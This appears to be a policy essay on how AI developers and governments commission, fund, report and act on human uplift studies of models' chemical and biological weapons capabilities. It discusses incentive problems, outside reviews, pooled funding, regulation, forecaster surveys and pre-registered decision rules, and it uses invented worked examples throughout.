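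The looser tie to releases probably matters little for help with known weapons, because Anthropic keeps its classifiers on whatever the next report's conclusion. It could matter more for help with novel weapons, because the company has been judging its models to be below that threshold by narrower margins, and a mistaken judgement could last until the next report. A company can limit this danger by releasing the model with the stricter safeguards while the question is open, which is the right choice in the invented example at any probability above about 21%.

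Anthropic has retained one promise to delay. If it develops a highly capable model (one that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. It reflects the argument that a company gives up less by delaying, and protects more people, when nobody else is about to release the same thing. But the lead on Epoch AI's index lasts a median of seven weeks, so a company will seldom have clear evidence that it is so far ahead, and a two-month study could easily outlast its lead.

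## Settle who commissions and pays for the study

A developer that funds a human study bears the full cost and any delay, but much of the benefit goes to others. Rival companies learn roughly what models like theirs can do, governments learn whether they need new rules, and developers of later models start with a better estimate of the risk. A study can therefore be worth its cost to society even when no single company has a reason to pay for it.

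### Why a worthwhile study can go unfunded

Suppose the hypothetical $1.9 million study would be worth $1 million to each of five developers. Any one of them would lose $900,000 by paying for it alone, so none does. The study would be worth $5 million to the five together, and if they split the cost equally, each would pay $380,000 and end up $620,000 better off.

Each developer does even better if the other four pay and publish the result, so each has a reason to claim it isn't interested and wait. One remedy is a pledge that takes effect only if all five sign. A company that refuses then loses the study, so refusing costs it $620,000 instead of saving it $380,000.

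Esposito and Zhang (2026) analyze a related problem for benchmarks in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. Society should keep spending on better tests until an extra dollar adds only a dollar of value. A private producer captures only a share α of that value, so it stops when an extra dollar earns it only a dollar. If α is 0.2, an extra dollar would still add five dollars of value for society at that point. Esposito and Zhang conclude that public money should pay for part of the work. Their result follows from the assumption that α is below 1, and nobody has measured α for human studies.

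A low α can also push a developer towards a cheaper study design. When p is 25% in the invented example, the 500-person laboratory trial is worth $11.25 million and costs $3.5 million, while the computer-based study is worth $6.75 million and costs $0.3 million. Ignoring delay, society gains more from the laboratory trial. But a developer that captures half the value would gain $2.1 million from the laboratory trial and $3.1 million from the computer-based study, so it would choose the computer-based study. It would prefer the laboratory trial only if it captured more than about 71% of the value.

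How much a study is worth to a developer also depends on whose harm it counts.

| Invented example: harm the developer counts ($M) | Switching point | Value of the study at p = 25% ($M) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (everyone's) | 25% | 11.25 |
| 50 | 50% | 3.25 |
| 10 (its own lawsuits and lost customers) | None | 0 |

In the last row, strong safeguards cost $20 million and would save the company at most $8 million, so no study result would lead it to choose them.

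### Reasons to avoid, weaken or prolong a study

Information can't have a negative value to a developer that is free to ignore it, but it can to one that has promised to act on the result or that a regulator can force to act. Suppose the company in the last row has promised to add strong safeguards if the study finds uplift. At p = 25%, the study finds uplift 23.75% of the time, so the safeguards cost the company $4.75 million on average, while the harm they prevent is worth only $1.6 million to it. The study therefore leaves the company $3.15 million worse off before it has paid the researchers. This gives the company a financial reason not to commission the study, even though the study is worth $11.25 million to society.

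A company in this position may never commission the study, or may run it and keep a bad result private. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, give the example of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. An unpublished result is only a warning sign of this, because companies also withhold results to keep dangerous details secret. Researchers can put a right to publish in their contract, as one person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested, but a researcher who depends on the company for access may not be able to insist on it.

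A better protection is a rule that makes it expensive to avoid the study. The precautionary rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy did this, because a company that avoided the study would still have to pay for the safeguards.

A company that wants a reassuring headline can also commission a weak study. At p = 25%, the invented study with a detection rate of 0.8 reports no uplift 76% of the time. With a detection rate of 0.3, that rises to 89%. A careful reader would give the weaker result less weight, but many readers will see only "no significant uplift". Outsiders can estimate the detection rate if the company publishes the number of participants and the success rate it expects without AI.

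Expert-graded studies can be weak in less visible ways. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on that model, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons. But the reviewers think that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the exercises behind that judgement, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. They also think Anthropic gave the model too small a budget on one automated task about designing RNA sequences, which can make a model look less capable than it is. The model had a million tokens, worth about $50, and the reviewers estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the resources.

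Experts are scarce, so none of this shows that a company wanted a weak result. Outside graders help because their pay and careers depend less on the result. SecureBio refuses funding that is contingent on its results and controls its own methods, analysis and write-up. Developers see its reports before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal.

Companies can also call for more study to put off acting. Such requests are hard to refuse because more evidence is nearly always useful. The tobacco industry used research this way for decades, and a 1969 memo at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson included the line, "Doubt is our product." McCaslin and colleagues also cite the industry's selective funding of friendly scientists.

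At p = 40%, the invented developer's expected loss is $12 million higher with ordinary safeguards than with strong ones in each six-month service period, so delaying strong safeguards until a year-long study ends adds $24 million of expected loss, mostly to other people. A company that wants the answer can run the study with strong safeguards on. The signs of stalling are that the company has named no result that would make it act, has set no date, and is using the weaker safeguards in the meantime.

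A registered decision rule deals with all three. Before recruiting anyone, the company files its note of the decision with an outside body, adding the study's detection rate and what the company will do if the study runs late. If the company also publishes the note, outsiders can check whether it followed the rule.

### What STREAM asks companies to report

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to write STREAM, a standard for how developers report tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Under STREAM, developers should state in advance, where possible, which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and which evidence would prove their conclusions wrong. If people graded the work, developers should describe who the graders were, how they graded and how often they agreed. Developers should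 also disclose how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave those out of its report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

The standard is mainly for benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. It also covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test, so a company could run a trial with ten participants and report it perfectly. Still, good reporting would let readers see that the trial had ten participants. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that company reports often leave unclear whether people had a day or a week for the task, or whether it was a planning exercise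 or a multiple-choice exam.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outside reviewer can check more than a reader of published reports can, by seeing the evidence behind them. SecureBio has done this for the chemical and biological risks in one of Anthropic's recent Risk Reports. The Mythos 5.1 reviewers want the same for every major release, with an assessor who sees the non-public data the company relied on, asks its staff follow-up questions, and publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic gave outside groups a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess some other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk.

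METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, on whether models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had concluded that this risk was very low, and METR published its judgement that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the reviewers had non-public evidence, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reader with only the public report would have struggled to assess Anthropic's argument, because it relied heavily on private tests and monitoring.

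Outside review can produce an unwelcome finding that the public gets to read, but Anthropic mostly decides when a review happens. In thezvi's account of the policy, the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive public review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand a review, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it has not done so. Reviewers who hope to be invited back also have some reason to be gentle, and rules about funding don't remove that incentive.

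### Ways to share the cost

In his METR post, Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool contributions to pay for trials, or that government AI institutes could run them. Pooling suits trials because the companies can share the fixed costs and one control group. If five developers each ran a trial the size of Active Site's, they would need 765 participants in total. A single shared trial with 77 participants for each developer's model and 76 controls would need 461.

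Pooling funding solves the free-rider problem, but the study could still be weak because five companies may all welcome a null result. Somebody else would need to choose the design. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, founded in 1980, is a useful precedent. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers jointly fund its research on air pollution, so it doesn't depend on a single funder that wants a particular answer.

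Companies could also share test tasks. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed that groups of organisations build common libraries of them, because of the "huge economies of scale". One advised surveying experts and decision-makers, before a study starts, on how well its tasks represent the real danger. If a library is public, developers could train models on its tasks. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping benchmark questions secret and publishing the procedures, an approach that would work for many human studies too.

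Companies often release products in stages because they can't serve everyone at once. If a developer lets academics help choose who gets access first, comparing early and late users gives an estimate of uplift at little extra cost. This could work for programming or customer service. It doesn't work for weapons, because developers are trying to avoid waiting to see what early users do with them.

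Government institutes are the obvious bodies to commission trials that serve the whole industry, because a government should take into account harm to everyone. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes the UK's AI Security Institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates leading models. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that the government gave the institute an extra £120 million in October 2026. At CNA's exchange rate, that would pay for more than 80 trials at Active Site's price, though the institute has many other jobs.

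A shortage of teams that can run a large trial, rather than of money, may be holding the institutes back. Righetti wants organisations to pool their efforts and build more such teams. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, to start from the worst outcomes, work out which capabilities would lead to them, and only then develop tests. Companies already run many varied biology tests, so a public body adds most by running the few rigorous ones that companies won't.

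### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In the same week, the UK announced a new institution that might seem able to commission and pay for the study. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in company commitments. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

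The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office mentions neither human studies nor the testing of AI models, so nobody should count on the lab to fund uplift trials. Its mission does cover helping the UK understand biological threats, including those that AI makes possible, which leaves room for such studies later. The company contributions would cover little of their cost, because credits can't pay participants or rent a laboratory. If the lab tested its sponsors' models, it would need rules like SecureBio's.

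### What the law asks for

According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report publicly on their safety evaluations. None of the three laws requires a human study.

The EU comes closest to requiring human studies. Its AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists human uplift studies as one possible method, alongside benchmarks and adversarial testing. A regulator could argue that a saturated benchmark no longer reflects the state of the art, but a company could reply that the code lets it choose its methods. In California, a developer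 must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it can do both after running only automated tests.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed terms for a new law that would keep this approach. Developers would test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, explain their own methods, and publish summaries and regular risk reports.

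### Whether to require human studies

One argument for letting developers choose the method is that human studies are often a waste. A company gains nothing from a trial if it already uses strong safeguards and would keep them whatever the result. Requiring a trial for every release would also overwhelm the few teams able to run them. Methods change faster than statutes, and a company forced to run a study it doesn't want is likely to run the cheapest one that complies. Benchmarks also have an advantage, according to Epoch AI, because they are the only biological tests whose results outsiders can easily compare across companies and over time.

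The case for requiring studies is that they are worth more to society than to the companies that would pay for them. Companies free to choose have relied heavily on benchmarks, even as the benchmarks saturated. A company that pays for a careful trial, or waits for one, loses ground to a rival that doesn't, whereas a rule puts the same burden on both. Governments also have no other reliable way to get the evidence, because the developer controls access to the unfiltered model.

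A law can reconcile the two cases by requiring human evidence only when a company wants to rely on it. Once the cheap tests can no longer rule out danger, the law could make strong safeguards the default and allow ordinary ones only after a study supports them. A company that kept the strong safeguards would not need a study.

This would reverse the incentive to avoid looking. Strong safeguards would cost $20 million for a developer at 27% that ignores harm to others. The invented study costs $1.9 million and would release the developer from those safeguards about 75% of the time, saving it $15 million on average. The developer would be eager to commission that study, but it would prefer a weaker one, since a detection rate of 0.3 would release it 88% of the time and save $17.7 million. The law would therefore have to set a minimum detection rate for a stated size of uplift, or let a regulator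 approve the design.

Drug regulation already works roughly like this. The company that wants to sell a medicine pays for the trials, and the regulator decides what evidence it will accept. But a drug stays on the market for decades, long enough to repay years of testing, while an AI model may last six months. An AI regulator would therefore have to accept a trial of an earlier model, updated with cheap tests of the new one. It would also need staff who can judge a trial's design, and would have to hire them from the same small pool of people who know how to run one.

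## Check what a finished study changed

A $1.9 million study justifies its cost only through the decisions it changes. Whoever commissioned it should compare what people believed and did before and after the result. Few such comparisons are public. The best one concerns the Active Site trial, because the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the same forecasters before and after they learned the result.

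### What forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many beginners would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast of completion | Internet only | Internet and AI |
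|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts were between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how many beginners would finish and how much AI would help.

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, but they expected AI to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, while the superforecasters expected it to double. These ratios of medians are crude, but they suggest that the virologists' main mistake was about how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. A developer that misjudges the success rate without AI will recruit too few people for its study, and one that misjudges the effect of AI will misjudge the danger.

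Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are noisy. None of their tests found a statistically significant difference, although the virologists' higher forecast for the AI group came close. When they resampled the forecasters to see how much the ranking depended on who took part, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. The superforecasters probably did better, but a developer shouldn't drop virologists from its panel because of one trial.

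### How far the result moved estimates of risk

The institute also asked for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

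If forecasters who changed their minds had been equally likely to move up or down, a split as lopsided as 26 to nine would happen less than 1% of the time. But the trial may not have caused all of the change. The forecasters had also seen one another's estimates and three months of other news. Next time, the institute could isolate the effect of a trial's result by telling it to a random half of the forecasters and surveying everybody again before telling the rest.

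The drop is also close to the limit of what the survey can measure. The median forecast was 0.3% assuming a 2026 repeat would find a 5% success rate with AI, and 0.2% without that assumption, even though most forecasters expect a rate near 5%. Medians from different questions and slightly different groups needn't agree exactly, but this gap is as large as the change after the trial.

Forecasters changed their estimates much more on whether novices could complete a full protocol for recovering a virus, a question closer to the trial. An outbreak also requires a virus that spreads and somebody who wants to cause an outbreak or is careless enough to, and the trial measured none of these. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best didn't hold very different views about outbreaks either. Their median estimate was 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it.

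### Valuing a trial from a survey

A government could use a survey like this to value a trial before paying for it. It needs the probability of each result, the risk given each result, and the action it would take in each case. It can then calculate the trial's expected value of sample information (EVSI) without assuming a detection rate, provided that the forecasters allowed for the trial's errors when they said how much a result would change their forecasts.

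The institute asked forecasters to imagine that Active Site repeats the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast of outbreak risk in 2028 was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did.

The difference between 0.3% and 0.7% is 0.4 percentage points, which on a loss of at least $1 trillion is at least $4 billion a year in expected damage. Learning that the risk is 0.7% doesn't prevent an outbreak, so that amount counts as value only if an action changes. The same is true when the estimate falls. The drop from 0.3% to 0.2% lowered the estimate of expected damage by $1 billion a year, but the trial made nobody safer. A lower estimate is worth something only if it leads somebody to relax a precaution that costs more than it saves.

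These forecasts cover accidents as well as attacks. They would count a virus that escaped from a well-run laboratory even if nobody there had used AI, and a chatbot filter wouldn't have stopped it. The difference between two forecasts is therefore a better guide to what safeguards could prevent than either forecast alone, though part of that difference may still come from accidents, such as well-meaning amateurs growing organisms they can't contain.

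Suppose a government is considering a rule that would require strong safeguards across the industry and screening of DNA orders. The rule would cost $1 billion a year and prevent half of any risk above 0.3%. Preventing half may be a modest assumption. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, an earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached several hypothetical capabilities. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, experts who assumed screening and safeguards lowered their forecasts almost to the starting level.

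If 25% of the AI group finish, the rule prevents $2 billion of damage and costs $1 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion. If 50% finish, the net gain is $4 billion. If 5% finish, the rule wastes $1 billion. If the risk rises in a straight line between the forecasts, the rule breaks even when about 15% of the group finish. The value of a trial depends on how likely the government thinks each result is.

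| Invented example: chance that 5%, 25% or 50% finish | Choice without a trial | Value of the trial ($M) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9%, 0.1%, 0% | No rule | 1 |
| 99%, 1%, 0% | No rule | 10 |
| 95%, 4%, 1% | No rule | 80 |
| 50%, 35%, 15% | Rule | 500 |

In the second row, a 1% chance of a $1 billion gain is worth $10 million, several times the price of the trial. The table assumes that the government would pass the rule after an alarming result. If there is only a 10% chance that it would, the same trial is worth $1 million, which is less than its price.

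### Whether to repeat the trial

After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to finish in a 2026 repeat, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. For a 2030 repeat, the median was 11%. The invented government would change its policy at about 15%, so a forecaster who took the 2026 range literally would not expect a repeat that year to change the policy.

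The range is too narrow to describe uncertainty about a trial of this size. Even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, the share finishing in a group of 77 would fall between 6% and 7.5% only about 18% of the time, when exactly five people finished. The range shows how closely the forecasters agree on a central estimate. They had just seen the same result and one another's answers, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

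The forecasters' record on AI progress is another reason for doubt. In the earlier survey, experts and superforecasters thought that models wouldn't reach the hypothetical capabilities until at least 2030, but further work with SecureBio indicated that models already had some of them. For the trial, forecasters made the opposite error and expected too much of AI. Errors in both directions suggest a wider range, but not necessarily a higher median.

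However, the trial's transcripts and notebooks suggest a higher estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined the molecular cloning task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the laboratory work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis recorded 56 as choosing correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. If better advice had put all 60 on a workable plan and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the group would have finished this task, twice the actual number. If that also doubled completion of the whole sequence, about 10% would have finished, well above the range that forecasters gave for 2026. This calculation probably overstates how many would have finished, because the people who chose a workable plan may also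 have been better in the laboratory.

A government deciding whether to pay for a repeat should instead ask forecasters how likely it is that more than 15% of the AI group will finish. If they say 1%, and the government would act on such a result, a repeat is easily worth $1.9 million. The trial's size also matters, because a repeat with 153 people would detect a rise from 5% to 25% more than 95% of the time, but a rise from 6.6% to 15% only about half the time.

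### What developers and governments did

By November 2026, no developer, regulator or government institute appears to have publicly credited the trial with changing its safeguards or policy. Companies had already made their main changes when the result appeared. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported OpenAI's new precautions on 18 June, eight days before the trial's participants started work. OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the "High" level in its policy. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI acknowledges that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, but says the stakes justify acting early.

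After the result, these companies kept their safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in the same month as the trial, put Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 protections and left the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. It called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". OpenAI later released a specialised biology model, and *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports that the model met the "High" threshold but not the "Critical" threshold above it.

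Anthropic later loosened its biology filters, but this probably wasn't a response to the trial, since the company gave false positives as its reason and kept virology blocked.

The US and British governments also acted on biosecurity in 2026 without citing the trial as the reason. In February, two US senators introduced a bill that would require screening of DNA orders. Transformer connects the bill to a federal screening framework that missed its deadline. The British measure was the new AI Biosecurity Lab.

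Companies seldom explain every reason for their decisions, so the trial may have influenced some in ways that were never made public. For instance, it may have strengthened the case against even stricter safeguards, and outsiders can't see measures that a company considered and dropped.

Leaving safeguards unchanged could also have been the right response, because newer models soon replaced the ones in the trial. The trial's counts would lower the invented developer's probability from 27% to about 11%. But if each new release has a 10% chance of being the first dangerous one, the probability rises to 28% after two releases.

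Smaller human studies have reached decision-makers in time. Anthropic ran its planning trials on Claude 4 models before releasing them, so the results could inform its choice of ASL-3. Paskov and colleagues write that uplift studies increasingly inform deployment decisions, which seems true of studies like these, but the largest laboratory trial so far has not yet informed one.

### Belief, action and baseline

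A finished study can change what people believe, what they do, or how well they can interpret the next study. Only a change in what people do produces value straight away, though the other two can lead to value later.

Some researchers measure the value of information by belief alone. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, test how well AI models can pick questions whose answers will shift forecasts of later events. They define the value of an answer as the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when a probability is 50%:

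value = H(p) − E[H(p′)], where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability before the answer and p′ is the probability after it. Dai and colleagues estimate this value from how far each belief moved, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The move from 0.3% to 0.2% is worth about 0.0003 bits, while a move from 50% to 60% on an unrelated question is worth about 0.03 bits, a hundred times as much. Yet the first move concerns $1 billion a year of expected damage, and the second might not affect any decision. The measure is useful for comparing questions with similar stakes, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to buy a trial.

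The trial's most lasting result is probably its baseline, the share of beginners who finish without AI. Before the trial, the groups' median estimates of this share ranged from 8% to 30%. Five of 76 people finished, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 15%, a range below the virologists' median. Righetti argues in his METR post that the baseline will help people interpret a later trial that finds a gain of, say, 15 percentage points.

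The baseline also helps researchers design the next trial. If the invented developer, at a probability of 25%, assumes as Active Site did that about 19% of the internet-only group will finish, it would buy the 153-person trial, which is worth $3.2 million after costs if the true rate is 6.6%. If it knew the true rate, it would buy the 500-person trial, worth $7.8 million after costs. The baseline is then worth $4.6 million to this one developer, more than the original trial cost.

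A baseline goes out of date as well. People searching the web in 2026 see AI-written summaries above the results and have had another year to get used to chatbots. Researchers should recruit a new internet-only group for each repeat and use the old one mainly to decide how many people they need. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the result a "snapshot" of mid-2025 and commits the organisation to repeating the work. According to MATS's *Active Site*, a page for prospective collaborators, the group is also considering studies of expert uplift, for which a baseline from beginners would be little help.

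### Rules written before the result

Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, and their analysis plan before they learned which participants had used AI. This makes it harder to pick the most striking comparison afterwards. These steps don't settle what anyone should do about the result, but a pre-registered decision rule does.

The Active Site trial shows why a study needs a rule, set beforehand, for which figure counts. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards could quote the raw risk ratio of 0.79, and a campaigner who wanted stricter ones could quote the pooled estimate of 1.42.

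The rule can simply be a threshold for how many more people must finish in the AI group than in the internet-only group before strong safeguards become the better choice. Suppose the invented developer commissions a trial with 250 people in each group, expects 6.6% of the internet-only group to finish, and counts a model as dangerous if it doubles that share. The developer can then calculate the threshold using Bayes' rule and a normal approximation.

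| Invented example: probability of danger before the trial | Extra people who must finish with AI |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 8 |
| 40% | 7 |

Experts who start at 10% and 40% disagree a good deal, but their cut-offs are only four people apart. They could avoid a later argument by agreeing on a cut-off of eight before the trial. The full rule might be: "If at least eight more people finish with AI, we will use strong safeguards. If fewer do, we will use ordinary ones from 1 March. If the result is late, or more than a fifth of participants drop out, we will use strong safeguards until we have a better answer." The last part is needed because trials often end with a missing or unclear result.

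The best-known rules of this kind in AI are the "if-then" commitments in Anthropic's original 2023 policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* presents them as a way to prepare for risks that did not exist when the company wrote the policy but could appear quickly. They worked less well than Anthropic hoped, partly because the company had no test that could clearly show when a model had met an "if" condition. A rule attached to a particular trial avoids that problem because anyone can count how many people finished.

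A company can still abandon a rule it has published. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives an Anthropic author's personal view, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said it might drop commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Readers still got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself. Unless a regulator or a contract enforces a published rule, it works mostly by making a change of mind visible.

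A developer can reasonably depart from its rule in some cases. If a much stronger model comes out during the trial, for example, the developer shouldn't relax its safeguards on the new model because a rule about the old one allows it. It should publish its reason for departing from the rule before it acts, so that outsiders will notice if its reasons always favour the cheaper action.

### Keeping a record of forecasts and results

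Nobody can tell from one outcome whether a study was worth its cost. A trial that finds nothing may still have been worth running if there was a fair chance that it would find a danger, just as insurance can be worth buying in a year without a fire. Dai and colleagues face the same problem because, for each question, they see only the answer that occurred and not how beliefs would have moved after the other one. They address this by averaging over 293 questions, using prediction-market prices from just before and just after each answer.

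AI developers and governments could do something similar on a smaller scale. For each study, they would record the price, the forecasts of the result and of the risk given each possible result, the registered rule, the actual result, the new risk estimate, and what the decision-maker did. Each item would improve a different input to the next calculation.

Comparing past forecasts with results would show how much to widen the next survey's range. If the middle half of forecasts contained the result in only three of ten studies, rather than about five, that range is probably too narrow. Forecasts of laboratory work and of benchmark scores should go in separate columns, because forecasters have been too optimistic about one and too pessimistic about the other.

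The column for actions would let the government estimate, rather than guess, how likely it is to act on a result. Suppose four studies in the record gave results that should have triggered a stricter rule, and the government adopted one after three of them. It could then multiply the value of the next trial by roughly three quarters, which would reduce the value of the trial in the earlier table from $10 million to $7.5 million. Four cases is very few, but at present most people who commission a study implicitly assume that somebody will act on it.

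The record should include unfinished and unpublished studies. In their test of AI models, Dai and colleagues give a proposed question a score of zero if it is too vague to answer. If they dropped such questions instead, models could raise their average by asking vague ones. An abandoned trial should likewise appear in the record at its full cost with no value, or trials will look like better purchases than they are.
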